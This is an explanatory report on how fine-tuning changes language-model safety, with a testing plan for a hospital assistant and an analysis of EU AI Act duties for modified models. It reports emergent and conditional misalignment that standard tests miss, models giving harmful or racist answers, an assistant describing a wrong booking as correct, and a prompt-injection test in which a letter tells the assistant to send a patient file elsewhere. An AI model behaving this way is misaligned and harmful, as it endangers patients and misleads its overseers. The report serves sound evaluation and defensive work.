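Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the original eight questions. The same models scored 0.18 for discrimination on the larger test, so a builder who relied on the eight questions would have missed this problem.

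### Reversing the change

Good behaviour can also spread from narrow training, which can make misalignment easier to remove. Wang and colleagues gave the GPT-4o they had trained on 6,000 insecure answers another 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each step. Its misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent, which was a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent, even though the misalignment had come from insecure code.

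The model corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The invented example gives the same result. If g starts at 3 and c at 1, training on good answers about health reduces g to 0 but leaves c at 1, so some harmfulness remains in code. Training on good answers about code reduces both to 0.

These figures may overstate how complete the correction was. On a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. Rao and colleagues at first saw their Qwen model recover just as quickly, after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

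Ordinary tests can also miss misalignment that remains in a model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies, including mixing harmless examples into the bad data and training on harmless examples afterwards. With all three, a model could seem well behaved in standard tests but become broadly misaligned again when a prompt contained certain cues, which were sometimes hard to predict.

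Stopping the training early might prevent the problem, but the evidence conflicts. Schreiber and Goldstein saved several versions of each model during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they found a version that had learned at least 90 per cent of the task and was not yet measurably misaligned. This fits poorly with the idea that the broad change is easier, because in the invented example harm spreads to other subjects from the first step. But their test could have missed a small early change. Betley and colleagues followed a Qwen model through training and doubted that early stopping would be enough.

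Early stopping failed when the training data was reckless medical advice, because no version had learned 90 per cent of the task without doing worse on the sentence test. Customers who can't save intermediate versions can still lower the learning rate. Training GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 per cent of the usual learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98 per cent of the new skill.

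### What a builder can foresee

A builder could not reliably tell from a customer's training data which general traits it would bring out in a model. The same insecure code had different effects depending on whether the user had asked for it. In some cases, the data may contain no visible sign of the trait. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned.

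Measurements inside the model may give some warning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, while the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. To use such a warning, someone needs access to the fine-tuned model and must know which feature to watch. Wang and colleagues found theirs by starting from misbehaviour they already knew about. Li and colleagues' distance measure can indicate which questions a harmful dataset will affect most, but they tested it on datasets already known to cause harm.

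Fine-tuning may amplify faults a model already has, so the builder can look for them before release. OpenAI's version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide in response to ordinary personal problems, and it did so more often after being fine-tuned on harmless human-written data. A customer with good data could therefore worsen a small existing fault, and would be unlikely to discover this by testing only the task the data were meant to teach.

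## Testing a model after it has been adapted

Most people who publish a fine-tuned model do not document its training data, and very few mention safety. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 derivatives of four small open models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model) from a January 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face. They kept the 1,298 derivatives whose description pages contained words about fine-tuning or safety, then had a language model check what each page documented.

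| Documented on the page | Derivatives | Share of all 2,688 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1,067 | 40% |
| Training method | 1,060 | 39% |
| Training data | 362 | 13% |
| Anything about safety | 147 | 5% |
| All four | 65 | 2% |

The word filter may have removed a few well-documented models, so the true shares could be slightly higher. But the safety question was easy to satisfy. In their list of models, the researchers counted even a note that the maker had deliberately removed the refusals as a safety note.

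Han and Takahashi then tested eleven of the Llama and Qwen derivatives against the instruction-trained originals on 15 benchmarks. General ability was lower in all eleven, by 0.6 to 16.9 points. Safety was lower in eight and higher in three, with changes from a 14.2-point loss to an 18.5-point gain.

The safety notes were a poor guide to these results. The derivative that lost 14.2 points had a note about content safety, and its maker had trained it on a content-safety dataset. A Llama derivative with no safety note gained 6.2 points. The researchers chose the eleven models for variety and included some that their makers had trained to be harmful, so the results don't show how common each kind of change is.

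### Whether a safe base model gives a safe derivative

A hospital short of time might rely on the base model's published safety score, but whether that works depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model. The table shows average refusal rates on harmful requests, calculated from each model's starting point and the changes that Seth and colleagues measured, described earlier.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After mathematics | After code | After general instructions |
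|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 34.4% |

After training on mathematics, the four models stayed in the same order. After training on code, the model that had started last came first, and only two of the six pairs of models kept their order. After training on general instructions, three of the six pairs did. With four models and one run each, these results are only an illustration, but the base score seems to predict the order after training best in the cases a hospital has least reason to worry about.

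Medical models also show that a model's safety before fine-tuning does not reliably predict its safety afterwards. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested models on high-risk medical questions in ten categories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers 1.6 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 20.7 per cent, so Llama looked like the safer starting point. One medical derivative of Llama gave unsafe answers only 4.8 per cent of the time, but another, UltraMedical, did so 61.2 per cent of the time, compared with 26.9 per cent for the fine-tuned Qwen.

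UltraMedical also shows how much a safety result depends on the test. In Nakao and Takemoto's robot tests, the UltraMedical models were consistently safer. Both results could be right, since refusing to ignore an alarm and refusing to give dangerous medical advice are different skills.

In the largest comparison, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and the same model often improved on some tests while getting worse on others. They conclude that a safety assessment of the base model can't replace an assessment of the fine-tuned model.

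A safer base model can also lose more safety when it is adapted. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical ethics in Japanese over three-turn conversations, compared two Qwen3 models with medical versions made from them. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50. The 32-billion-parameter model's score started higher, at 6.40, and fell by more.

### A test plan for a hospital's assistant

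Suppose the hospital's assistant drafts discharge summaries, answers questions from staff, looks up records, and books follow-up appointments. The hospital should test the original model and the fine-tuned one with the same prompts, settings, and scoring. Otherwise it can't tell whether fine-tuning caused a difference.

A comparison of before and after can't reveal a fault that both models share, so each test also needs a minimum acceptable score.

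| Test | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | A specialist that is no better than the original | Lost abilities and unsafe answers |
| General ability | Worse arithmetic, reasoning or instruction-following | Loss of a skill outside the benchmarks |
| General safety | Weaker refusals, or harmful answers to everyday questions | Harms specific to medicine |
| Medical harms | Dangerous advice that general tests leave out | Harms that nobody wrote a prompt for |
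| Needless refusals | Refusal of legitimate questions from staff | Bad answers to the questions it accepts |
| Confidence and unfamiliar cases | Confident mistakes about children or contradictory notes | Unusual cases that the test doesn't include |
| Actions with tools | A wrong booking described in correct words | Faults in the real record system |
| Complete product | Bad combinations of model, prompt and filters | A weakness in the model that a filter hides |

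### The target task and general ability

To test the target task, doctors could compare summaries without knowing which model wrote them. The notes should come from patients who don't appear in the training data, and some should come from later months or other wards.

The hospital must also check that its test can tell a good model from a bad one. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 27 very small language models (16 million parameters) on GLUE, a set of language tasks. The models differed widely before fine-tuning, with perplexities from 89 to 384, but after full fine-tuning they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1. Five models that started from random weights scored between 50.9 and 52.6, so the test could not distinguish models that had been pre-trained from those that had not. The hospital can guard against this by including a model it knows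 is weak.

The general ability tests should cover skills that the assistant needs but that rarely appear in its training data, such as unit conversion or following a required format. The hospital should repeat these tests after any safety repair. In one of Seth and colleagues' comparisons, a repair method called SCRUB reduced a model's score in school mathematics to zero, which a test of refusals alone would not have shown.

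### Safety, medical harm and needless refusals

A low safety score can mean that the model has stopped answering sensibly. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. When they gave it harmful requests, it often replied with a single letter too. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked 48.7 per cent of the model's answers as harmful, up from 27.0 per cent before fine-tuning, even though the single-letter replies gave no help with the harmful requests.

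Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring how coherent the answers are as well as how safe they are. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the model's task. The hospital, for example, could test the model by putting a harmful request inside a set of ward notes as well as by making the request directly.

Testing an adapted model only with English prompts may miss safety problems if staff or patients use other languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports an experiment in fine-tuning on harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold in some settings, depending on the training and test languages. General ability scores did not reliably indicate these increases.

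Tests of harms specific to a profession can reveal problems that the other tests miss. Seth and colleagues' loan model kept most of its general refusals, and its score for decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524. But its refusal rate on prompts that invited unfair lending fell from 8.3 per cent to zero. The drop was only about 8 points because the original model already refused few of these prompts, so the lender needed a minimum standard as well as a comparison with the original model.

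For medical harms, an automatic judge can score most of the answers if clinicians check a sample. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) did this with PatientSafetyBench, a test of answers to patients. The judge and the clinicians agreed on whether an answer was safe 88.8 per cent of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, particularly when most answers are safe, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

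kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The kappa was 0.73, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 58 per cent agreement. The judge achieved nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement over that level.

A model can also improve on all these safety tests by refusing too much. One of Han and Takahashi's Qwen derivatives, which its maker had trained to use software tools, gained 18.5 points on safety, but its acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by 29.7 points. XSTest, a public benchmark, tests for excessive refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. The hospital could write similar pairs from its own work, such as the nurse's question about sedatives and a request for help secretly sedating someone.

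### Unfamiliar cases, tools and the complete product

Ordinary test cases resemble the training data, so the hospital should alter some of them. It could remove a child's weight from the notes or add two conflicting allergy records, then check whether the assistant points out the problem. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version on cases altered in similar ways. The medical version did worse on every safety-related measure. Among the cases with contradictions, it failed 12 that a stronger model got right, while the original failed 8. A gap of four cases is weak evidence by itself.

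If the assistant gives a confidence level with each answer, the hospital can also check its calibration. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 80 are right, and another 100 with 60 per cent confidence and 60 are right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the average calibration error is 5 points. This average can hide dangerous differences between groups, such as good calibration for adults and poor calibration for children, so the hospital should calculate it for each group.

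To test how the assistant uses tools, the hospital needs a copy of its record system with invented patients. It should score the changes to the records, because an assistant can write "I have booked the appointment" after booking it for the wrong person. Some test documents should contain hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a letter from another clinic might include an instruction to send the patient's file elsewhere.

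The last test covers the product staff will use, including its system prompt (its standing instructions) and any filters. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. They point out that their results don't predict how each model behaves with its own usual prompt.

Testing only the complete product would be a mistake, however. The clinical assistant failed to refuse 13 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 42.5 per cent afterwards. If a filter blocked nine-tenths of those answers, users would receive answers to 1.3 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 4.25 per cent afterwards. With 200 prompts, the hospital would miss a difference that small more often than not. It would then have a much weaker model that depended almost entirely on one filter.

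### How many prompts a test needs

Two models can get different scores by luck, because a test includes only some of the requests that people might make. For two separate sets of n prompts, with refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

If the clinical assistant's fall from 87 to 57.5 per cent was measured on 200 prompts per model, its standard error is about 4.2 points. The fall is seven times as large, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 21 to 38 points, so testing more prompts would not change the conclusion.

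Small falls need far more prompts. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number needed for each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Fall in refusal rate | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|
| 87% to 77% | 230 |
| 87% to 82% | 820 |
| 87% to 84% | 2,160 |

With 200 prompts, the hospital could reliably detect only a fall of about 11 points or more.

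Giving both models the same prompts helps a great deal, provided the analysis compares their results prompt by prompt. Most prompts get the same result from both models, so only the prompts on which the results differ give evidence of a change.

Suppose the hospital uses 600 prompts. The original model refuses 522 (87 per cent) and the fine-tuned one 504 (84 per cent). If the analysis ignores the pairing, the standard error is 2.0 points, so a fall of 3 points could easily be luck. But suppose the fine-tuned model answers 30 prompts that the original refused and refuses 12 that the original answered. If fine-tuning had made no difference, we would expect about 21 in each direction. McNemar's test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

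(30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) = 2.8.

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level, so the same answers now give good evidence of a real fall.

Pairing helps more when the models differ less often. To detect a 3-point fall with 80 per cent power, the hospital needs about 430 prompts if the models differ on 5 per cent of them, 610 if they differ on 7 per cent, and 1,480 if they differ on 17 per cent. If their answers were unrelated, they would differ on about 25 per cent, and pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed.

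These numbers hold only if each prompt adds independent evidence. Ten versions of the same question about sedatives provide less evidence than ten different questions would, so a large test with many near-duplicates provides less evidence than its size suggests.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the model is safe. If refusals fall from 87 to 85 per cent on two separate sets of 200 prompts, the confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 9. The hospital should decide in advance how large a fall it could accept, say 5 points, and approve the model only if the whole interval is within that limit. Here the interval includes larger falls, so the hospital would need to test more prompts.

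Rare but serious failures, such as dangerous dosing errors, need a different calculation. If a model makes no such errors in n independent tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. After 200 clean tests, the true rate could still be 1.5 per cent. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, the hospital would need about 3,000 tests without an error.

### Variation between runs

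Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can produce different levels of safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They saved 150 checkpoints in all and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests.

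In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on the Dolly instructions fulfilled 73 to 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the random seed. Random variation in the answers alone would typically produce a gap of about 5 points between the highest and lowest of five results. The training runs themselves probably differed too, although some of the additional gap may come from selecting the most extreme case.

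Fraser and colleagues found that even a single checkpoint gave inconsistent answers at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user in one attempt and made racist remarks in another. Testing each prompt only once can therefore miss a failure that users will meet later.

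Paramkusham found a much larger gap between seeds. Three versions of Gemma-2 2B, trained with different seeds on financial data mixed with general assistant replies, failed to refuse 2.0, 15.0 and 69.5 per cent of harmful requests. In most of the study's setups, the loss on held-out data hardly varied between seeds, so a hospital that checked only the loss would have had no warning.

The number of training runs to test depends on what the hospital wants to know. If it has already chosen one file to install, it needs to test that file thoroughly, and the results of other runs don't matter much. If it wants to know whether a training method is safe, it needs to test several runs. Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing one run on a million prompts still leaves an uncertainty of 3 points about the method, while averaging five runs reduces it to about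 1.3.

### Disagreement between judges and tests

A small scoring mistake can make a fine-tuned model look much less safe than it is. Paramkusham first counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", and calculated that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70.2 per cent of harmful requests after legal fine-tuning. But the model often wrote the phrase with a curly apostrophe, and the search recognised only straight ones. Correcting this lowered the figure to 10.2 per cent.

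Language-model judges can also be unreliable. Han and Takahashi used three, which all agreed on only about 22 per cent of the roughly 280,000 answers checked. Any two agreed on between 36 and 53 per cent. Using one judge instead of a majority vote could turn an apparent gain in safety into a loss, so it is uncertain whether the smaller changes in their results are gains or losses.

Random mistakes by a judge also make real changes look smaller. Suppose a judge recognises 90 per cent of refusals but mistakes 10 per cent of other answers for refusals. A true fall from 87 to 84 per cent would appear as a fall from 79.6 to 77.2 per cent. Without pairing, the number of prompts needed to detect the fall rises from about 2,160 to 4,600 per model.

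Two accurate judges can disagree about a model's safety if they measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same answers for compliance and for harm. Compliance scores were generally higher, because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving dangerous help. In Llama-3.2-1B, harm often fell during fine-tuning while compliance rose. Results also depended on the choice of prompts. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of clearly harmful requests.

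The hospital should therefore choose its tests and judges before it sees any results, and report each result separately. An average could hide a serious failure on the test that most resembles the hospital's work.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the model in one setup. The table suggests which tests to repeat after common changes.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
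| New training data, or another run on the same data | All of them |
| New base model | All of them, on the new original as well |
| Compression | Task, general ability, safety and unfamiliar cases |
| Safety repair | Task, general ability, safety and needless refusals |
| New system prompt, filter or temperature | Complete product, including safety and needless refusals |
| New tool | Actions with tools and the complete product |
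| New group of users or new language | Task, safety and unfamiliar cases for that group |

A change in the data can matter even when the task stays the same. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes models with up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 real messages from a booking service. On average, the share of harmful requests they clearly refused fell from 42.6 per cent to less than 10 per cent. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information. A hospital that changes how it removes patients' names should treat the result as new data.

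If the hospital installs a compressed copy of the model it fine-tuned, it should run its final tests on that copy, because compression can make the model less accurate. In the experiment with OLMo-2-1B described earlier, storing each weight in 4 bits halved the ordinary model's score in school mathematics.

Temperature is easy to overlook because changing it doesn't change the model's weights. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral showed no clear difference. They recommend testing at every setting users can choose.

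The hospital should keep one set of prompts private and unchanged so that it can compare versions over the years. When staff report problems, it should add new prompts separately. If it changes the judge, it should score the old answers again with the new one.

### Who has the information

No single organisation usually has everything that these tests require, whatever the law says about who must run them.

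| Information | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the original model | The builder, and the hospital if it downloaded the weights |
| Details of safety training and known weaknesses | The builder |
| Fine-tuning data, settings and seeds | Whoever did the fine-tuning |
| Unseen patient notes and reports of mistakes | The hospital |
| Judgement about what is medically dangerous | Clinicians |
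| System prompt, filters and records of tool use | Whoever runs the finished product |

A hospital that buys a fine-tuned model may have only its patient notes and clinicians to test it with. It can still test how well the model performs its task and check for medical harms, but it can't repeat the training to measure variation between runs. If the supplier doesn't name the base model, the hospital also can't compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

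When the builder hosts the fine-tuning, outsiders may not know what they are measuring. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the resulting models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original. The researchers could see from the training log that OpenAI had run a safety evaluation, but they couldn't tell which other protections the company had added or where. During the tests, OpenAI also flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten prompts in the benchmark, which they then had to drop.

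Later tests would need far fewer prompts if builders published the original model's answer to every prompt along with its average score. With only the average, testers are limited to an unpaired comparison, which in the earlier example would need about 2,160 prompts per model instead of 610. Until builders publish these answers, a hospital should save the original model's answers before fine-tuning, especially if the builder hosts the model and could withdraw it.

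## The European Union's rule on who answers for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places one set of legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models, and another on companies that supply AI systems for high-risk uses, such as assessing people's credit. The Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model after another company has fine-tuned it, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

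The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) base responsibility for a modified model on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A company that modifies a model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand conversations uses less than a millionth of the original compute.

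### Models, systems and their providers

The Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A hospital that builds an assistant around someone else's model and puts it into service may be the provider of that system.

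| Role | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus model evaluations, measures against systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
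| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, data governance, logs, human oversight, a conformity assessment before release, and correction of faults afterwards |
| Company that modifies a general-purpose model | None as a model provider, unless the modification changes the model significantly |

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market.

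A hospital can expect fairly basic information from the builder. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the model's intended tasks, its architecture, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't include the original model's answers to individual safety prompts, which would make the hospital's own tests much cheaper. The builder's test results go in separate documentation for the authorities. Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare either document, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

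The guidelines also treat the same training differently depending on who does it. If the builder continues to train its own model, the result is legally still the same model, and the builder's duties cover it throughout its life. A builder that made a medical version would therefore have to keep any required documentation up to date, while a hospital that did the same training on the same data would usually have no such duty. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the builder's online service, it may be unclear which of them modified it. The European Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

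### Duties in force and duties postponed

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules but kept the main dates for general-purpose models. It did this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for changing the Act.

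| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

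The Commission can now fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but providers of older models have longer to comply. Meta released Llama 3.2, the starting point for the clinical assistant described earlier, in September 2024, so it has until August 2027 to meet any duties it has for that model under these rules.

In December 2026, a hospital that lightly fine-tunes a model does not have the duties of a model provider, and does not yet have those of a high-risk system's provider. Other laws still apply to it, including those on medical devices and personal data. So do some other parts of the AI Act, such as the requirement that providers of new chatbots make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

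The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover a system already in service when they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital that installed its assistant before then could therefore avoid the rules until it made such a change. Mayer Brown considers the timing unclear for public authorities, which could affect public hospitals.

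### The one-third threshold

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification is an "indicative criterion" of such a change. It works like a presumption, but the Commission can still judge each case on its facts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so most companies will probably treat the one-third threshold as binding.

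A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the builder used. If it can't reasonably find out or estimate the amount, a fixed number replaces the one-third calculation.

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Training compute known or possible to estimate | One third of that compute |
| Compute unknown, model with systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
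| Compute unknown, any other general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The fixed numbers are usually stricter. If the builder used 10²⁴ operations and published the figure, a modifier could use up to 3.3 × 10²³. If the builder kept the figure secret and nobody could estimate it, the limit would be ten times lower. Customers can therefore take on legal duties because a builder didn't publish its figure, although few of them train enough to reach even the lower limit.

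A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own changes. Suppose a company trains a model on another 2.5 trillion tokens of medical text. It has to document that training, adopt a copyright policy for the new text and publish a summary of that text, but it doesn't have to describe the data that the original builder used. If the company is outside the EU, it normally also has to appoint a representative there.

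These limits reduce the modifier's duties much less when the original model has systemic risk. The modified model then counts as having systemic risk too, so the modifier must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission justifies this by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

A company can also become the provider of a model without training it. If a model's builder has clearly excluded the EU market and another company puts the model into a system for use there, the second company counts as the model's provider.

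The guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't explain how to count a chain of changes. Three companies could, one after another, each add training worth 20 per cent of the original compute. The final model would have had 60 per cent more training compute than the original, but no company would have used more than a third of the original compute. Chains of derivatives are common on Hugging Face, though most steps use far less compute than this.

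### The hospital's fine-tuning in numbers

The clinical assistant makes a good test of the threshold. It had about 3 billion parameters, and its makers fine-tuned it on 8,000 consultations. A common estimate for a language model of this kind is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more. If an average consultation has 500 tokens, one pass through the 8,000 consultations covers 4 million tokens. If the original model was pre-trained on 6 trillion tokens, its total is close to 10²³ operations.

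| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| One third of pre-training | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10²² |
| One pass through the consultations | 4 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The hospital would have to repeat the pass 500,000 times to reach the threshold. Even if the consultations were ten times as long and the hospital made ten passes, its compute would still be only 1/5,000 of the threshold. LoRA would reduce the compute further. The guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so the hospital could do this calculation by hand.

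Training of this size still sharply weakened the clinical assistant's refusals, and Guo and colleagues seriously damaged a model's safety with only 100 harmless examples. Compute also doesn't measure the kind of data used, which can determine whether a model loses a few of its refusals or nearly all of them.

The threshold may even move in the wrong direction as pre-training gets longer. The parameter count appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the limit for full fine-tuning is a third of the original number of tokens. A builder that doubles the length of pre-training therefore doubles the amount of fine-tuning a customer can do without becoming a provider. Yet Springer and colleagues found that longer pre-training made small models more sensitive to the same change in their weights. Most of that evidence comes from models too small to count as general-purpose under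 the guidelines, so it is a reason for caution about larger models but doesn't prove that they behave the same way.

It's also doubtful that a loss of refusals would meet the underlying legal test, however much compute the fine-tuning used. A model that refuses less often hasn't clearly become more general or more capable. The test also covers systemic risk, but only the most advanced models pose that risk, so this part is unlikely to apply to a 3-billion-parameter assistant. It could apply to a leading model whose safeguards somebody had removed, and the Commission might then argue that even a very small amount of fine-tuning had changed the systemic risk significantly.

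### Why the Commission chose compute

Companies can calculate compute before training, and the result doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* called the similar 10²³ test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward for companies to apply.

A rule based on measured safety would be much harder to apply. The authorities would need to choose the prompts, the judge and how large a fall in safety counts. To find out whether the law applied to it, a small company might need hundreds of prompts to detect a modest fall in refusals, and another training run might give a different result.

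Setting the limit as a fraction of the original compute also avoids penalising people who modify large models. A fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²² operations would let a company train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 1.9 trillion tokens, but a 300-billion-parameter model on only 19 billion. Under a relative limit, the number of tokens allowed does not depend on the model's size.

The threshold also keeps the number of providers manageable. Hugging Face alone hosts well over a million models, and many of their makers are individuals or small firms. If every maker had to prepare a model provider's documents, many would probably stop publishing, and the authorities could not read all the documents from the rest. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it is mainly meant for the future, when companies may use much more compute to adapt models.

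These are good reasons to use compute to decide who must document training data and respect copyright, but weaker reasons to use it to judge whether a model's safety has changed. A company that trains on trillions of tokens has used a lot of other people's text. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that companies that modify a model can compromise its safety features and so make the rules for its original developer ineffective. They consider giving those companies direct legal duties as one remedy. The EU does this for small modifications mainly through its rules on high-risk systems.

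### High-risk rules depend on the use

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do, regardless of how much training was involved. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a loan model with very little compute, but a lender that used such a model to assess people's credit would have a high-risk system. From December 2027, the system's provider would need to manage its risks, check its data for bias and complete a conformity assessment before release. Those duties are much closer to the problem the researchers found, which was biased justifications for loan decisions.

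The hospital's position is less certain. AI in a medical device can be high-risk, but a program that only drafts discharge summaries may not be a medical device. A program that calculates drug doses is more likely to be one, even if the two use the same weights. The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a function intended only to assist users or save time no longer qualifies.

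The provider's own description of the system can therefore determine which rules apply. According to Mayer Brown's summary of draft guidance from May 2026, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. This makes it harder for providers to avoid the rules by being vague. To avoid that classification, a company that sells a general medical assistant would have to say plainly what the assistant is not for.

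Under Article 25 of the Act, a company also takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* separates this test from the one for general-purpose models. A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a tool for assessing emergency patients could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system even if it were far below the one-third threshold.

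These rules cover much of what the compute threshold misses, but only for the listed uses and products. A company could fine-tune a model for booking holidays and weaken its refusals as badly as the clinical assistant's without taking on either set of duties. Protection would then come only from the Act's general prohibitions and transparency rules, and from other laws.

### Approving changes before they happen

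The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles modified AI differently. A manufacturer's application to market a device can include a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes to the software and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The FDA issued the current version of its guidance on these plans in August 2025.

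Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan should describe the intended modifications, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes outside the plan can still require a new submission.

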